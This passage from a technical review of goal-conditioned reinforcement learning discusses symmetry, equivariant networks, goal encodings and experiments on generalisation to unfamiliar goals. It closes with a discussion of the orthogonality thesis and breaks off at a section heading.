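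4. Value iteration converges to the optimal values Q*, so Q*(Ts, Ta, Tg) = Q*(s, a, g).

If a is a best action for (s, g), then Ta is a best action for (Ts, Tg). An optimal policy can therefore be equivariant, meaning π(Ts, Tg) = Tπ(s, g), as long as it breaks ties consistently. *SWAP* (2026), a paper on robot parkour, breaks ties by choosing the mirrored action whenever several actions are equally good.

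A deterministic equivariant policy can fail when two actions tie for best. Suppose an obstacle stands directly between a robot and its goal, and the scene is its own mirror image. Passing on the left is as good as passing on the right, but the policy has to choose an action that is its own mirror image, which leads straight into the obstacle. A policy that chooses evenly at random among the best actions avoids this problem and is always equivariant.

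### From a goal at 0° to a goal at 90°

A point agent moves up to 1 m per step on an open floor, and all its training goals lie east of where it starts. It has learned to go from (1, 0) to (4, 0) by taking three 1 m steps east. Now it stands at (0, 1) and the goal is (0, 4), due north.

The new case is the old one rotated by 90° anticlockwise, which sends (x, y) to (−y, x). To find the right action, we rotate the new case back, which gives the familiar start and goal. The policy's action there is (1, 0), and rotating it anticlockwise gives (0, 1), a step north. With γ = 0.95, both cases have a value of 0.95³ ≈ 0.86.

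Symmetry supplies information that the training data lack. For the agent on a line, the rule a = g − s + c · max(0, g − 1) fits all the training data for any c. If shifting the start and goal by the same amount must leave the action unchanged, the action can depend only on g − s, so c must be zero.

### Which new goals a symmetry covers

A symmetry covers a new pair of start and goal only if it maps that pair to one from training. On the half table, sliding everything sideways is approximately a symmetry if the actions are small movements of the gripper and nothing gets too close to an edge. The push across the midline to a target on the left then becomes an ordinary push within the right half. Sliding also covers the 20 cm push from the front area to the back area, because moving that push 15 cm towards the front puts it entirely within the front area.

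Mirroring the table about its midline covers less, because it would help with only Yang and colleagues' left-to-left tasks, not the ones that cross the table. A push within the left half becomes a familiar push within the right half, but a push from right to left across the midline becomes one from left to right, which is just as unfamiliar.

A robot's heading is part of its state, so rotating the scene turns the robot along with its goal. If the robot has only walked straight ahead, rotation covers goals in every compass direction as long as the robot starts out facing them, but it doesn't cover a goal behind the robot.

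Rotations, translations and reflections preserve distance, so they can't turn a 30 cm push into a 50 cm one. Enlarging the scene would change the distance, but it isn't a symmetry because the arm can't scale up its movements beyond its limits. Reordering the blocks is a symmetry, but it doesn't change the number of blocks, so it can't turn a three-block task into a four-block one.

Symmetry can still help indirectly with distant goals. Myers and colleagues' proof covers long trips only between familiar states, but translation symmetry could extend short trips to an unvisited region, and planning invariance could then combine those short trips into a long one.

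A symmetry also carries over the agent's mistakes. Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, trained networks to predict the next state from a limited range of orientations, then tested them on the rest. In two dimensions, an ordinary network's error was 12.7 times as high in the worst unseen orientation as in the familiar ones, and in three dimensions it was 17.2 times as high. For an equivariant network, the ratio was 1.00, but its error in three dimensions was still 0.43, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1.

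As Wang points out, the ratio of 1.00 follows from the mathematics and mainly confirms that the code is correct. The ordinary network's failure is more informative, and it also affected control in a simulated pushing task. In that task, unfamiliar orientations raised the final error in the block's angle by 9.6° with ordinary networks but barely changed it with equivariant ones. These were small experiments by a single researcher.

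### Symmetry in the network

The simplest way to build in a symmetry is to choose coordinates that the symmetry doesn't change. For translations, the goal can be given relative to the agent's position. For rotations, the goal's direction can be measured from the agent's heading. Other features of the state, such as a gripper's absolute position, may need to be converted in the same way.

Equivariant layers instead restrict the network's weights. Tangri and colleagues added them to contrastive reinforcement learning, which scores an action by comparing features of the state and action with features of the goal. Their networks compute these features in groups of eight numbers, one for each rotation by a multiple of 45°. Rotating the input by 45° shifts the numbers in each group by one place, and the last number moves to the front.

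The score doesn't change if the state, action and goal rotate together. With four rotations instead of eight, suppose the state and action give (1, 2, 0, 3) and the goal gives (2, 0, 1, 1). The score is their dot product, 2 + 0 + 0 + 3 = 5. After everything turns by 90°, the lists are (3, 1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 0, 1), and the score is still 3 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 5. If only the goal turns, the score becomes 1 + 4 + 0 + 3 = 8, so the critic can still score actions by whether they lead towards the goal.

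Averaging each group into one number would also keep the score unchanged, but the score would then stay the same even when only the goal turned. Tangri and colleagues tested such a critic, and it learned far less efficiently.

In the offline tests, the equivariant agent helped most when data were scarce. After five demonstrations of reaching, it succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 57% for the ordinary agent. With ten, the rates were 97% and 90%. In one pushing task, its lead shrank from 15 points with ten demonstrations to 5 points with fifty. Both agents' scores come from their best saved versions, so the scores are probably somewhat too high.

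Tangri and colleagues tested on randomly sampled goals and didn't hold out any goal direction from training. Their results therefore show that symmetry reduces the amount of training data needed, but they are only indirect evidence about goals outside the training range. In a task where the goal's position hardly varied, an ordinary agent did best.

### Symmetry in the data

An experimenter can also add transformed copies of recorded trajectories to the training data without changing the network. In *Invariant Transform Experience Replay*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2019) reflected the trajectories of a simulated arm and also loosened the definition of reaching a goal. Together, the two changes made learning 13 times as fast for pushing, 3 times as fast for sliding and 5 times as fast for picking and placing.

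Pinneri, Bechtle and colleagues (2023), in *Equivariant Data Augmentation for Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested new goals more directly. They recorded 100 trajectories of a point mass that started at points across an arena and always stopped at its centre. An agent trained on these data scored zero on other goals. Hindsight relabeling couldn't help, because goals had to be states at rest, and the data contained only one, the centre.

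Their method, EDAS, looks for valid translations instead of relying on a person to specify them. It first trains a model f that predicts the next state. A shift u is valid if

f(s + u, a) = f(s, a) + u

The method then widens the range of shifts as far as it can without making the predictions worse. For the point mass, the range of position shifts grew to the limits of the arena, while the range of velocity shifts shrank to zero. Adding to the velocity changes where the mass goes next, so it isn't a symmetry. After training on the shifted trajectories, the agent did about as well on new goals as on the original one.

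EDAS can also find a symmetry that holds in only part of the arena. When Pinneri and colleagues added noise to the data from the right half, the method avoided sideways shifts, which would have moved trajectories into the region where its predictions were poor.

However, the check depends on the model's accuracy. The point mass had passed through most of the arena, so the model had data where the method tested its shifts. On the half table, no block has ever been left of the midline, so a prediction that blocks slide normally there would only be an extrapolation, and the table could be sticky on that side.

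### Learned equivalence

*Goal-Conditioned Batch Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Invariant Locomotion* (Mavalankar, 2020) added a training loss to make a network treat equivalent cases alike, which training on transformed copies alone doesn't force it to do. The data came from simulated robots learning to walk in one direction. Mavalankar turned each robot to a random heading at the start of a recorded trajectory and replayed the same joint commands to produce a rotated trajectory. The loss trained an encoder to give the same code to a state-goal pair and its rotated copy, and the policy chose its action from that code.

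The table gives each robot's average closest distance to the goal, so lower is better. The Minitaur and the ant both have four legs.

| Method | Humanoid | Minitaur | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight relabeling, sparse reward | 2.90 | 1.44 | 2.60 |
| Imitation, walking in one direction | 2.78 | 1.40 | 2.16 |
| The same, with rotated copies | 1.94 | 1.21 | 1.72 |
| Rotated copies and learned equivalence | 1.78 | 0.90 | 1.11 |

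For the humanoid, most of the improvement over plain imitation came from the rotated copies, while the learned equivalence contributed more for the other two. Results varied widely between attempts, with standard deviations of about 0.5 to 1.0 in the last row. The method needs a simulator to replay the commands, so it isn't purely offline.

In that work, a person specified the rotation. Hansen-Estruch, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, tried to learn which tasks are equivalent from their rewards. Their method gives similar codes to two state-goal pairs if the policy earns similar rewards on both at every step. It also trains a code for single states so that

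ψ(g) − ψ(s) ≈ φ(s, g)

where φ(s, g) is the code for the pair. A user can then show the robot a start and a goal from one scene, and the robot adds the difference to its own current state. In tests where a simulated arm had to press a button or move a drawer to match an example from a different scene, it succeeded 40.3% of the time. The next best method reached 28.0%.

Sparse rewards are a weak guide to whether two tasks are equivalent. If the policy needs five steps to push left and five to push right, the rewards are identical, so the two pushes count as the same task. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues acknowledge that the number of steps largely determines how similar two tasks appear.

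Abbasfar, Azimmohseni and Rohban (2026), in *Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation*, compare the recorded actions instead. They trained an agent to move in many directions in a single maze, and made its behaviour depend only on features that affect how it moves. They then tested it in mazes with new layouts. This tests more than generalization to new goals, because moving the walls changes the dynamics.

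In one test, the skills stayed fixed while a second policy learned by trial and error to choose among them in the new maze. Average success was 82.9%, compared with 52.3% for HILP, an earlier method for learning skills. In the large ant maze, replacing the new representation with the reward-based one from 2022 reduced success to zero, which fits the weakness described above. The new method had no advantage in the maze it trained in, where it succeeded at 66.4% of new tasks and HILP at 71.7%.

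In another test, the agents received sample states from the new maze and planned a route with graph search, without further training. On four of the ant datasets, Abbasfar and colleagues' agent succeeded 55% to 76% of the time, while no other method exceeded 29%. With a point-shaped agent, for which raw coordinates are already enough for planning, their method succeeded only 34% to 53% of the time, compared with 72% to nearly 100% for ordinary value learning.

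### Edges, joints, gravity and cameras

In practice, symmetries usually hold only in part. A push that leaves a block 5 cm from the edge of a table would send the block to the floor if the push started 10 cm closer to that edge. A rotation about the arm's base works until a joint reaches its limit. Gravity breaks any symmetry that tilts the scene but preserves rotations about a vertical axis. Pinneri and colleagues could rotate a two-link arm freely only because their simulation had no gravity.

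Limits on the actions can also break a symmetry. If the motor command along each axis must lie between −1 and 1, the robot can move 1.41 units diagonally but only 1 unit along an axis. The set of possible moves is then symmetric under rotations of 90° but not of 45°.

*Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (Chang, Park et al., 2025) studies how far the errors from one broken symmetry can spread. Suppose a grid has an obstacle in one cell, and the three cells it maps to under 90° rotations are free. If the policy receives only the positions of the agent and the goal, a strictly equivariant agent has to treat all four cells alike. At best, it can learn to treat each cell as blocked a quarter of the time, so it expects to pass through the obstacle three times out of four and undervalues routes through the free cells.

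Value backups carry these errors to other states. Chang and colleagues prove that the optimal values of the real problem and the averaged one differ by at most

max δ(s, a) / (1 − γ), where δ = ε_R + 2γV_max ε_P

Here ε_R is the error in the reward at one state and action, ε_P is the error in the transition probabilities, and V_max is the largest possible value. With γ = 0.95, an error in one step can be multiplied by up to 20. The bound is too loose to predict the loss in this example, because ε_P is 0.75 at the obstacle, which makes the bound 28.5 even if no value exceeds 1.

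The damage was serious in some experiments. As Chang and colleagues added obstacles to a grid, the strictly equivariant agent's performance fell faster than any other agent's. In a reaching task for a robot arm that could turn its gripper freely, strict equivariance made training unstable or caused it to collapse. It did no harm in a simpler reaching task, and it was among the best methods in a swimming task with nearly exact symmetry.

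Chang and colleagues' method trains two networks to predict the next state, one equivariant and one ordinary. Where the predictions differ by an unusually large amount, the agent switches to an ordinary policy and values. The method did best at every number of obstacles. But they concede that if gravity breaks the symmetry almost everywhere, the method mostly uses the ordinary networks and gains little.

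Adding the obstacles to the state would restore the symmetry, because they would then rotate with the agent and the goal. But this doesn't help if the obstacles are fixed, because a rotated trajectory would describe a different room, and the agent would still have no data about unfamiliar goals in the real one. In a maze with irregular walls, a global rotation or translation therefore covers few or no new goals.

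A fixed camera causes a similar difficulty with images. Rotating the scene rotates the picture only if the camera looks straight down. Tangri and colleagues used a slightly tilted camera, and their equivariant agent still learned faster than the ordinary one. Partial symmetry can apparently help, though it may not be enough for goals outside the training range. In the *Bilinear Flow Policy* experiments, the policy with built-in symmetry reached far fewer new goals with images than with exact positions.

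Sometimes direction carries information. If every mug in the data has its handle on the right, a robot could use this to find a handle it can't see. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) shows that training on transformed copies and using an equivariant network both discard such information. Under gradient descent, an equivariant network learns the same solution from the original data as from data rotated in every direction.

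### Building symmetry in or learning it

Researchers disagree about whether to build a known symmetry into the network or to teach it with transformed data. The second approach has become more common. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, had an equivariant architecture, but AlphaFold 3 dropped it. According to *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026), transformed data give similar performance in such large projects with simpler code and less computation. The paper also notes that these projects involve only a small set of symmetries, including some that transformers learn easily.

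A built-in symmetry can also hinder learning. *The High Cost of Data Augmentation for Learning Equivariant Models* (2026) cites studies in which built-in symmetry hurt performance or made training harder. *SymVD* (2026) cites earlier robot experiments in which the symmetry narrowed exploration so much that the policy needed an expert's guidance to learn.

Building a symmetry into a network makes it exact and helps when the dataset is small. A network that learns the symmetry from transformed copies of its training data satisfies it only approximately. *The High Cost of Data Augmentation* shows that, for a simple linear model trained with random rotations, the remaining asymmetry shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of rotations, so halving it takes about four times as many rotations. A carefully chosen set of rotations can remove the asymmetry completely.

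One compromise is to encourage symmetry during training without building it into the network. *EquiBim* (2026) trains an ordinary network to control a two-armed robot, and adds a loss that penalizes any difference between the robot's action in a mirrored scene and the mirror image of its action in the original scene.

For goals outside the training range, the choice between these methods probably matters less than whether the agent uses the symmetry at all. In Wang's experiments, adding rotated copies lowered the ordinary network's error ratio from 12.7 or more to between 1.06 and 1.46. Small differences can still matter in tasks that require precision.

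Both approaches usually rely on a person to specify the symmetry. Training only on pushes to the right gives a network of any size no evidence that pushes to the left work the same way. EDAS sets the range of its shifts automatically, but Pinneri and colleagues still specified translation as the symmetry.

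## Experiments that separate missing skills from entangled encodings

Researchers who test symmetry or bilinear transduction usually train a new policy for each method. If the new policy reaches more goals, the old one may have lacked the behaviour needed to reach them, or it may have mishandled the goals. To find out which, an experimenter has to change one part of the failing agent and keep the rest fixed.

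### Five interventions

The most direct test is to change the goal input while keeping the policy fixed. The agent on the line failed at goal 5.5 but succeeded when it received 5.284 instead, so it already had the behaviour. Failing to find an input that works is much weaker evidence that the behaviour is missing, because the right input may be one that nobody tried. A success can also be an accident if the experimenter searches separately for each goal, so the experimenter should check that one rule for choosing inputs works for many goals.

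An experimenter can also replace the distant goal with waypoints inside the training range. If the agent then completes the trip, it can make all the necessary moves. But the waypoints also determine the route, so the result doesn't show whether the agent misread the distant goal or couldn't plan the way there. Myers and colleagues' comparison of success with and without planning has the same limitation. The test also requires familiar waypoints near the goal, and there are none if the goal is in an unvisited region.

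Retraining only the goal encoder automates the search for a better input. The agent on the line outputs 1.02g − 0.98s. If its encoder multiplies g by a single number w and everything else stays fixed, the w that best fits the correct moves is about 0.966 when starts and goals are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For a goal of 5.5, the agent now stops at 5.53, which counts as a success, although the encoder was trained only on familiar goals. An encoder with thousands of weights might fit the familiar goals equally well and still fail at 5.5, so a failure wouldn't prove that the skill is missing. Retraining on the new goals could make a success misleading, because a flexible encoder could store a separate solution for each one.

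To test for a missing skill, the experimenter trains the agent in the required behaviour without changing how it encodes goals. This practice should use familiar goals, unlike GOAT's further training, which covered the whole table. Even practice at familiar goals can change the features the network computes from the goal, so the encoder's weights need to stay frozen.

In the last intervention, the experimenter keeps the policy fixed and trains a small network, called a probe, to recover the goal from the policy's activations. If the probe is accurate for familiar goals but puts new ones in the wrong place, the encoding has probably distorted them, although the probe itself may extrapolate badly. An accurate probe proves little. For example, the agent on the line receives 5.5 as a plain number, so a probe could recover it exactly, yet the agent still stops at 5.72. The probe also doesn't test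 whether the agent can carry out the behaviour.

### Grasping with photographs and masks

A grasping experiment comes close to changing only the goal encoding. Wang, Bellinger and colleagues (2025), in *Versatile and Generalizable Manipulation via Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Grounded Object Detection*, trained a simulated arm to grasp a chosen object on a table. Five objects appeared in training, and another three appeared only in the tests. The arm had a camera near its gripper and received its goal in one of three forms:

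- a list of eight numbers, with a 1 for the chosen object and a 0 for each of the others
- a generic photograph of the object, which stayed the same throughout the attempt
- a mask, which is a black image with a white rectangle where the object appears in the camera's current view

The table gives success rates in percent.

| Form of the goal | Familiar objects | New objects |
|---|---|---|
| List of numbers | 13 | 20 |
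| Photograph | 62 | 28 |
| Mask | 89 | 90 |

With masks, the arm did as well on new objects as on familiar ones, so training on five objects was enough to learn a grasp that also worked on the other three. The photograph policy's 34-point drop therefore probably came from trouble finding the new object in the camera's view. This result is informative because masks closed the gap between familiar and new objects. In the *Bilinear Flow Policy* comparison, by contrast, replacing the fixed image features lowered success on familiar and new goals by similar proportions, which suggests a worse policy overall.

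However, unlike the photograph, the mask shows where the object is and changes as the camera moves, so the arm no longer has to recognise the object. If recognition counts as part of the skill, the photograph policy did lack a skill.

Wang and colleagues also trained a separate policy for each form of goal, with somewhat different settings, and tested only the best training run, so the photograph policy may simply have learned a worse grasp. The test was also lenient, since contact with one side of the gripper counted as success. The policy that received goals as a list of numbers scored 20% on the three new objects, even though their entries were always 0 in training and it couldn't have learned what they stood for. That score gives a rough idea of how often the arm touched the right object by accident.

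In a further test, the researchers kept the mask policy fixed but replaced the original masks, which used the simulator's exact object positions, with masks from Grounding DINO, a pretrained network that finds objects named in text. The arm still grasped 90% of familiar objects. It grasped a new object 82% of the time when that object was alone on the table, 79% with one other object present and 67% with two others.

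The researchers attribute the decline to wrong detections, which become more likely as objects are added. But extra objects can also get in the arm's way. Repeating the three-object test with exact masks would separate these two causes.

A policy that trained with the detector's masks did much worse, grasping 21% of familiar objects and 22% to 28% of new ones. The detector sometimes marked the wrong object during training, which probably kept the arm from learning to grasp reliably. A poor goal encoding during training can therefore cause a missing skill. Testing this policy with exact masks would show whether it had learned a usable grasp.

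### Goals as distances

Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, describe a goal by its distance from every state:

φ(g) = [d\*(s₁, g), d\*(s₂, g), …, d\*(s_K, g)]

Here d\* is the number of steps on a shortest path, in a world without randomness. The list contains enough information to reach the goal as quickly as possible. For each action, the agent looks up the entry for the state that the action leads to, and picks the action with the smallest entry. Noise in a goal photograph doesn't affect the list as long as the photograph shows the same underlying state.

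Park and colleagues first tried exact distances on the puzzle Lights Out. Some agents received the board itself, and others received its distances from 64 random boards. Both forms identify the board uniquely, but agents with distances learned faster and reached more goals. The comparison favours the distances, because a search program had already done part of the agents' work by solving the puzzle to calculate them. The researchers present the test only as a proof of concept.

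Their practical method learns the encoding from recordings. It trains a value estimate of the form ψ(s) · φ(g), then gives φ(g) to a separate policy in place of the original goal. On 13 tasks from OGBench, average success rose from 34% to 41% with one learning method, from 33% to 39% with another, and from 20% to 23% with a third. With the first method, success rose from 52% to 89% on the task of moving one cube with a robot arm, and from 35% to 60% with two cubes. It fell from 47% to 31% on a task where a four-legged robot dribbles a ball.

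The policies learned from the same recordings under both encodings, so some of the original failures with cubes came from the encoding. These tests didn't include goals outside the training range, but they show that a goal's form can matter even when the goal is familiar.

In another experiment, Park and colleagues made the goal input unfamiliar by adding random noise to the test goals in three environments. Success fell less with the learned encoding than with the original one. A little noise hardly changes what the robot has to do, so a missing skill probably doesn't explain the losses. A target on the left half of the table is a harder test because it changes both the input and the required movement.

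Encoding goals as distances doesn't bring such a target into the training range either. Suppose the agent on the line receives its goal as the number of moves from 0 and from 1. Every training goal is at most one move from each, while a goal at 5.5 is six moves from 0 and five from 1. A learned encoding would have to extrapolate to produce those numbers, and the policy would then receive inputs that were absent from its training.

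With camera images, all five learned encodings that the researchers tested, including their own, scored zero on two button puzzles. A policy given the original goal images scored 22% on the smaller puzzle and 65% on the larger. The learned encodings probably failed because they process the goal image separately, whereas the original policy stacked it with the current image before processing them. When the researchers made the original policy process the two images separately, it also scored zero.

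### Analogies and frozen skills

In an early example of re-expressing a goal for a fixed policy, Hansen-Estruch and colleagues (2022) used analogies between scenes. They trained the policy with codes for its own starts and goals, then tested it with a code from another scene.

The method that worked best with real goal images wasn't the best with analogies. With real goal images, an ordinary image autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct pictures, gave 52.2% success, compared with 44.0% for the method designed for analogies. The comparison between goal images and analogies is between separately trained policies, because the two kinds of policy take different inputs. The test scenes also varied in the same ways as the training scenes, so the results aren't direct evidence about goals outside the training range.

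The researchers then looked up examples with similar codes, which often showed the same task with different drawer colours and clutter. They also added the code for pressing a button in one scene to the code for a state in another. The closest match was an image of a pressed button in roughly the second scene's orientation. These checks resemble a probe, but they are only a few illustrations, with no accuracy score, and the policy could still act incorrectly on sensibly arranged codes.

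Abbasfar and colleagues' tests of frozen skills in new mazes are better suited to finding missing skills. Training a controller to choose among the skills resembles retraining only the goal encoder, but the controller also plans the route because it picks a new skill every few steps.

One set of frozen skills came from OPAL, an earlier method that learns by imitation. When OPAL learned from the short trajectories used for stitching, the controller succeeded 99.2% of the time in medium ant mazes and 98.0% in large ones. These rates fell to 2.1% and 0% when OPAL learned from noisy exploration data. With skills that HILP had learned from the same kind of exploration data, controllers reached 78.8% and 93.3%, so the controller training procedure could work in these mazes. OPAL had most likely failed to learn usable skills from the exploration data.

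Agents that learned to output motor commands directly, without frozen skills, averaged less than 1%, so practice in the new maze can't by itself explain the high scores.

The same experiments also show why a new encoding needs a test in the environment it was trained in. With the representation from 2022, Abbasfar and colleagues' method scored zero on new tasks even in its training maze, so its zero in new mazes is weak evidence that unfamiliar mazes caused the failure. With raw states instead of a learned representation, success was 44.2% in the training maze and 28.4% in new ones. The full method did better in new mazes, at 83.9%, than in its training maze.

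Changing the representation alone didn't help every method. HILP's success in new mazes fell from 44.9% to 25.1% with the researchers' new representation. The effect of an encoding therefore depends on the policy that uses it, and a failed replacement doesn't prove that the original encoding was sound.

### Failures in turning values into actions

An agent can have a clear goal and good value estimates but still act badly. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, studied two ways this happens. The policy may make poor use of the values, or it may enter states it never saw in training.

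Researchers first trained value networks, then used the same values to train policies in different ways. Across eight environments and more than 15,000 training runs, how the policy was trained often mattered more than how the values were learned. In a large ant maze with variable goals, one set of values gave 37% success with weighted imitation and 58% with a method that also adjusts actions toward higher estimated value. These figures are averages over different amounts of training data.

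Weighted imitation uses the same kind of weight as GOAT, exp(αA), where A is the advantage. If αA is 10 for one action and 2 for another, the first gets about 3,000 times as much weight. A few examples can then dominate training, and the policy overfits them. The other method can also produce actions somewhat more extreme than the recorded ones, which an average of recorded actions can't do.

To study unfamiliar states, the researchers measured each policy's error, or how far its actions were from an expert's. They measured it on the training data, on held-out recordings and in the states the policy reached by itself. They then let the agents continue training on their own experience in six tasks. In many of these tasks, the error fell only in the states the policy reached by itself, and the error in those states was also the best predictor of success.

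These six tasks had no variable goal input, so an entangled goal encoding can't explain the errors. The researchers acknowledge a weakness in the measure, which is that a policy can differ from the expert without being wrong if several actions are equally good.

Changing how a network receives position can reduce this kind of error. In another ant maze experiment, Park and colleagues replaced each coordinate with 32 numbers:

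x̃ᵢ = tanh((x − xᵢ)/δ)

The reference points xᵢ are spread across the maze at intervals of δ. Each number is close to −1 when the robot is far to one side of its reference point and close to 1 when it is far to the other side, so a small movement changes only a few of them. The original coordinate can be recovered from these numbers. A policy trained by imitation had nearly the same error as before on recorded states but a lower error in the states it reached itself, and it succeeded substantially more often. The researchers don't specify whether they also transformed the goal's coordinates, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the goal encoding from that of the state encoding.

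They also suggest a correction that works as a test. Both networks stay frozen, and each action moves slightly in the direction that the value network rates more highly:

a ← a + β ∇ₐQ(s, a, g)

The researchers tried the correction on tasks without variable goals, where it often helped, so the goal g is an addition here. If a frozen agent starts to reach a new goal with the correction, its value network already had useful estimates for that goal that the policy hadn't used. If the correction doesn't help, the values may be wrong or the required movement may be too far from the policy's usual one.

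Value learning also matters. In the same study, agents in an ant maze with sparse rewards scored zero with one way of learning values, regardless of how they turned those values into actions, and 12% to 24% with another. In the 2025 experiments on horizon reduction, by several of the same researchers, value errors built up as goals got farther away. *Dual Goal Representations* reports a case where training a separate policy lowered the success rate. In a large ant maze, a policy based directly on the learned distances succeeded 58% of the time, compared with 28% for the full method. The full method did better on the other five tasks in that comparison.

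### The best explanation for each kind of new goal

The table shows how these tests apply to the four ways a goal can lie outside the training range. Unvisited regions take up two rows because agents seem to fail for different reasons when reaching for a point on the other side of a table and when sliding a puck farther.

| New goal | Best-supported explanation | Main evidence | Missing experiment |
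|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen pairing | The learning rule doesn't join moves that the data contain | With the same short trajectories, graph search reached 88.3% in the giant ant maze and imitation 0% | Freeze the imitation policy and give it waypoints between start and goal |
| Longer distance | Value errors and difficulty in choosing a route | Standard methods also fail at distant goals within their training range | Train one agent up to 10 m and another up to 50 m, and test both at 50 m |
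| Unvisited region: reaching to the other side | Entangled encoding | A linear model trained on the same demonstrations reached the new points almost exactly | Shift the state and the goal into the familiar region before a frozen policy receives them |
| Unvisited region: sliding a puck farther | Missing skill | The recordings contained no long slides, and GOAT reached only 29.0% of far targets | Try many goal inputs on the frozen policy and measure how far the puck goes |
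| More blocks | Undecided for separate cubes, missing skill for tall towers | Each cube needs a familiar kind of push, while taller towers need more precise placement | Hide all but three cubes from the frozen policy |

Robot policies that ignored new instructions in familiar scenes are an exception to the first row, because they could already do many of the new tasks but mishandled the goal.

The linear model's success at reaching shows that the demonstrations contained enough information, but the standard network may still never have learned to make the required movements. All the demonstrated goals were on one side, so it may not be able to move the gripper far enough the other way. An experimenter could check this by giving the frozen network a wide range of goal inputs and recording where the gripper goes.

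Shifting the scene would be a cleaner test than mirroring it, since small gripper movements stay the same after a shift, so the experimenter wouldn't have to alter the network's output. But shifting makes both the state and the goal familiar. In Yang and colleagues' pushing tasks, an unfamiliar start lowered success nearly as much as an unfamiliar goal, so if the agent succeeds after a shift, its original failure might have come from the state encoding rather than the goal encoding.

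The sliding results also have other possible explanations. GOAT reached some far targets, so it could sometimes hit the puck hard enough, unless those targets were only slightly beyond the recorded range. GOAT also learns by weighted imitation, so its value network may have assigned higher values to harder hits without the policy learning to make them. The correction based on the value network would test this without new training.

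If no goal input makes the frozen policy hit hard enough, the next step would be to train the arm with a heavier puck and nearby targets, so that it learns to hit harder while its goals stay familiar. The policy would need the puck's weight as an input, and the encoder would have to stay frozen. If the arm could then slide the original puck to far targets, it had most likely lacked the skill before this training. If it hit hard enough but still missed, the remaining problem could be the goal encoding or the precision of the shot.

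Hiding three of six cubes from the frozen policy would give it a familiar number of objects. If it then placed the visible cubes as reliably as in training, the extra objects in its input probably caused the earlier errors. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the arm could bump into the hidden cubes. Placing those cubes out of the arm's way would reduce that risk.

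## What limited goal ranges mean for the orthogonality thesis

A goal-conditioned agent takes its goal as an input. If its skill stayed the same whatever the goal, one highly capable agent could pursue almost any goal. The orthogonality thesis is the broader claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, and it is a premise of the standard argument that advanced AI could threaten humanity. The failures of trained agents on unfamiliar goals cast doubt on one step in the case for the thesis.

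### The thesis and its qualifications

The usual form of the orthogonality thesis comes from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he argues that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only because it helps achieve something else. His examples of possible final goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and making as many paperclips as possible. If he is right, we can't infer from a machine's intelligence that its goals are good or even sensible.

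Bostrom qualifies the thesis. A very simple system may not have the memory for complex goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Perhaps an agent also has a goal only if the goal is integrated with its decision-making, a condition that matters a good deal for trained agents. Bostrom claims only that the combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, so building a superintelligent agent with a chosen goal could still be very hard.

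In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong (2013) defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complex that checking them would cripple the agent. He argues that a highly intelligent agent can exist with more or less any other final goal. He doesn't try to show that intelligence and goals vary freely as an agent develops.

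Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia article edited by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. In the weak form, for any tractable goal, there is a possible agent that pursues it. In the strong form, such an agent also needs nothing complicated or twisted in its design, and the only difficulty it faces is that of the goal itself. For example, nobody could make a certain hash of the universe's quantum state equal zero, so an agent's failure to do so wouldn't count against the thesis.

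### A planner with a replaceable objective

If aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made, we would have no special trouble estimating how many paperclips a plan would produce or looking for a plan that produces a lot of them. Arbital uses this example to argue that an agent could make the same estimates, look for the same plans and act on them without being paid, because that is how it chooses its actions.

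Such an agent can choose its action by the rule

a\* = argmax_a Σₒ P(o | a) U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o after action a, according to the agent's model, and U(o) is the score of that outcome. A new goal changes U but not the model or the search. For the agent on the line, the model could be s′ = s + a, and the search could try moves between −1 and 1 and pick the one that ends closest to the goal. This agent reaches a goal at 5.5 as easily as one at 0.8.

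Armstrong makes a similar argument with AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises whatever reward signal it receives and that no real computer could run. AIXI can pursue any measurable goal, because one can turn any such goal into a reward signal. Armstrong then imagines an agent with AIXI's resources designing a smaller agent that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal. He also considers an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. If people could build one, they could connect it to an ordinary agent with any goal G. That agent would ask the Oracle what each of its options would lead to and choose the best one for G.

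Armstrong and Arbital also give other arguments, but the reasoning common to these examples goes roughly as follows:

1. An agent can consist of a planner and a replaceable objective.
2. The planner's competence does not depend on which objective someone inserts.
3. Competence and final goals can therefore combine freely.

The second premise has to allow for some goals being harder than others, so a fair measure of competence compares the planner with the best possible agent that has the same goal and resources. In a discussion below the Arbital article, Yudkowsky suggests that the thesis would be true if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with equal resources. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had taken the thesis to mean that this efficiency approaches 100% as systems become more sophisticated. He thought 99% confidence in the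 thesis was far too high on either reading.

AIXI is not fully neutral between goals. AIXI-tl, a computable version, can only have goals that are functions of its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. According to Arbital, giving it the goal of creating diamonds in the environment would not be easy. *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis*, a preprint that claims to refute the thesis, objects that AIXI can perform arbitrarily well or badly depending on the abstract computer that defines it. AIXI favours simple hypotheses about the world, and that computer determines which hypotheses count as simple. This shows that AIXI's competence depends on its starting assumptions, but not that it depends on the goal. A defender of the thesis can choose a suitable computer and then change only the reward.

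### The second premise and trained agents

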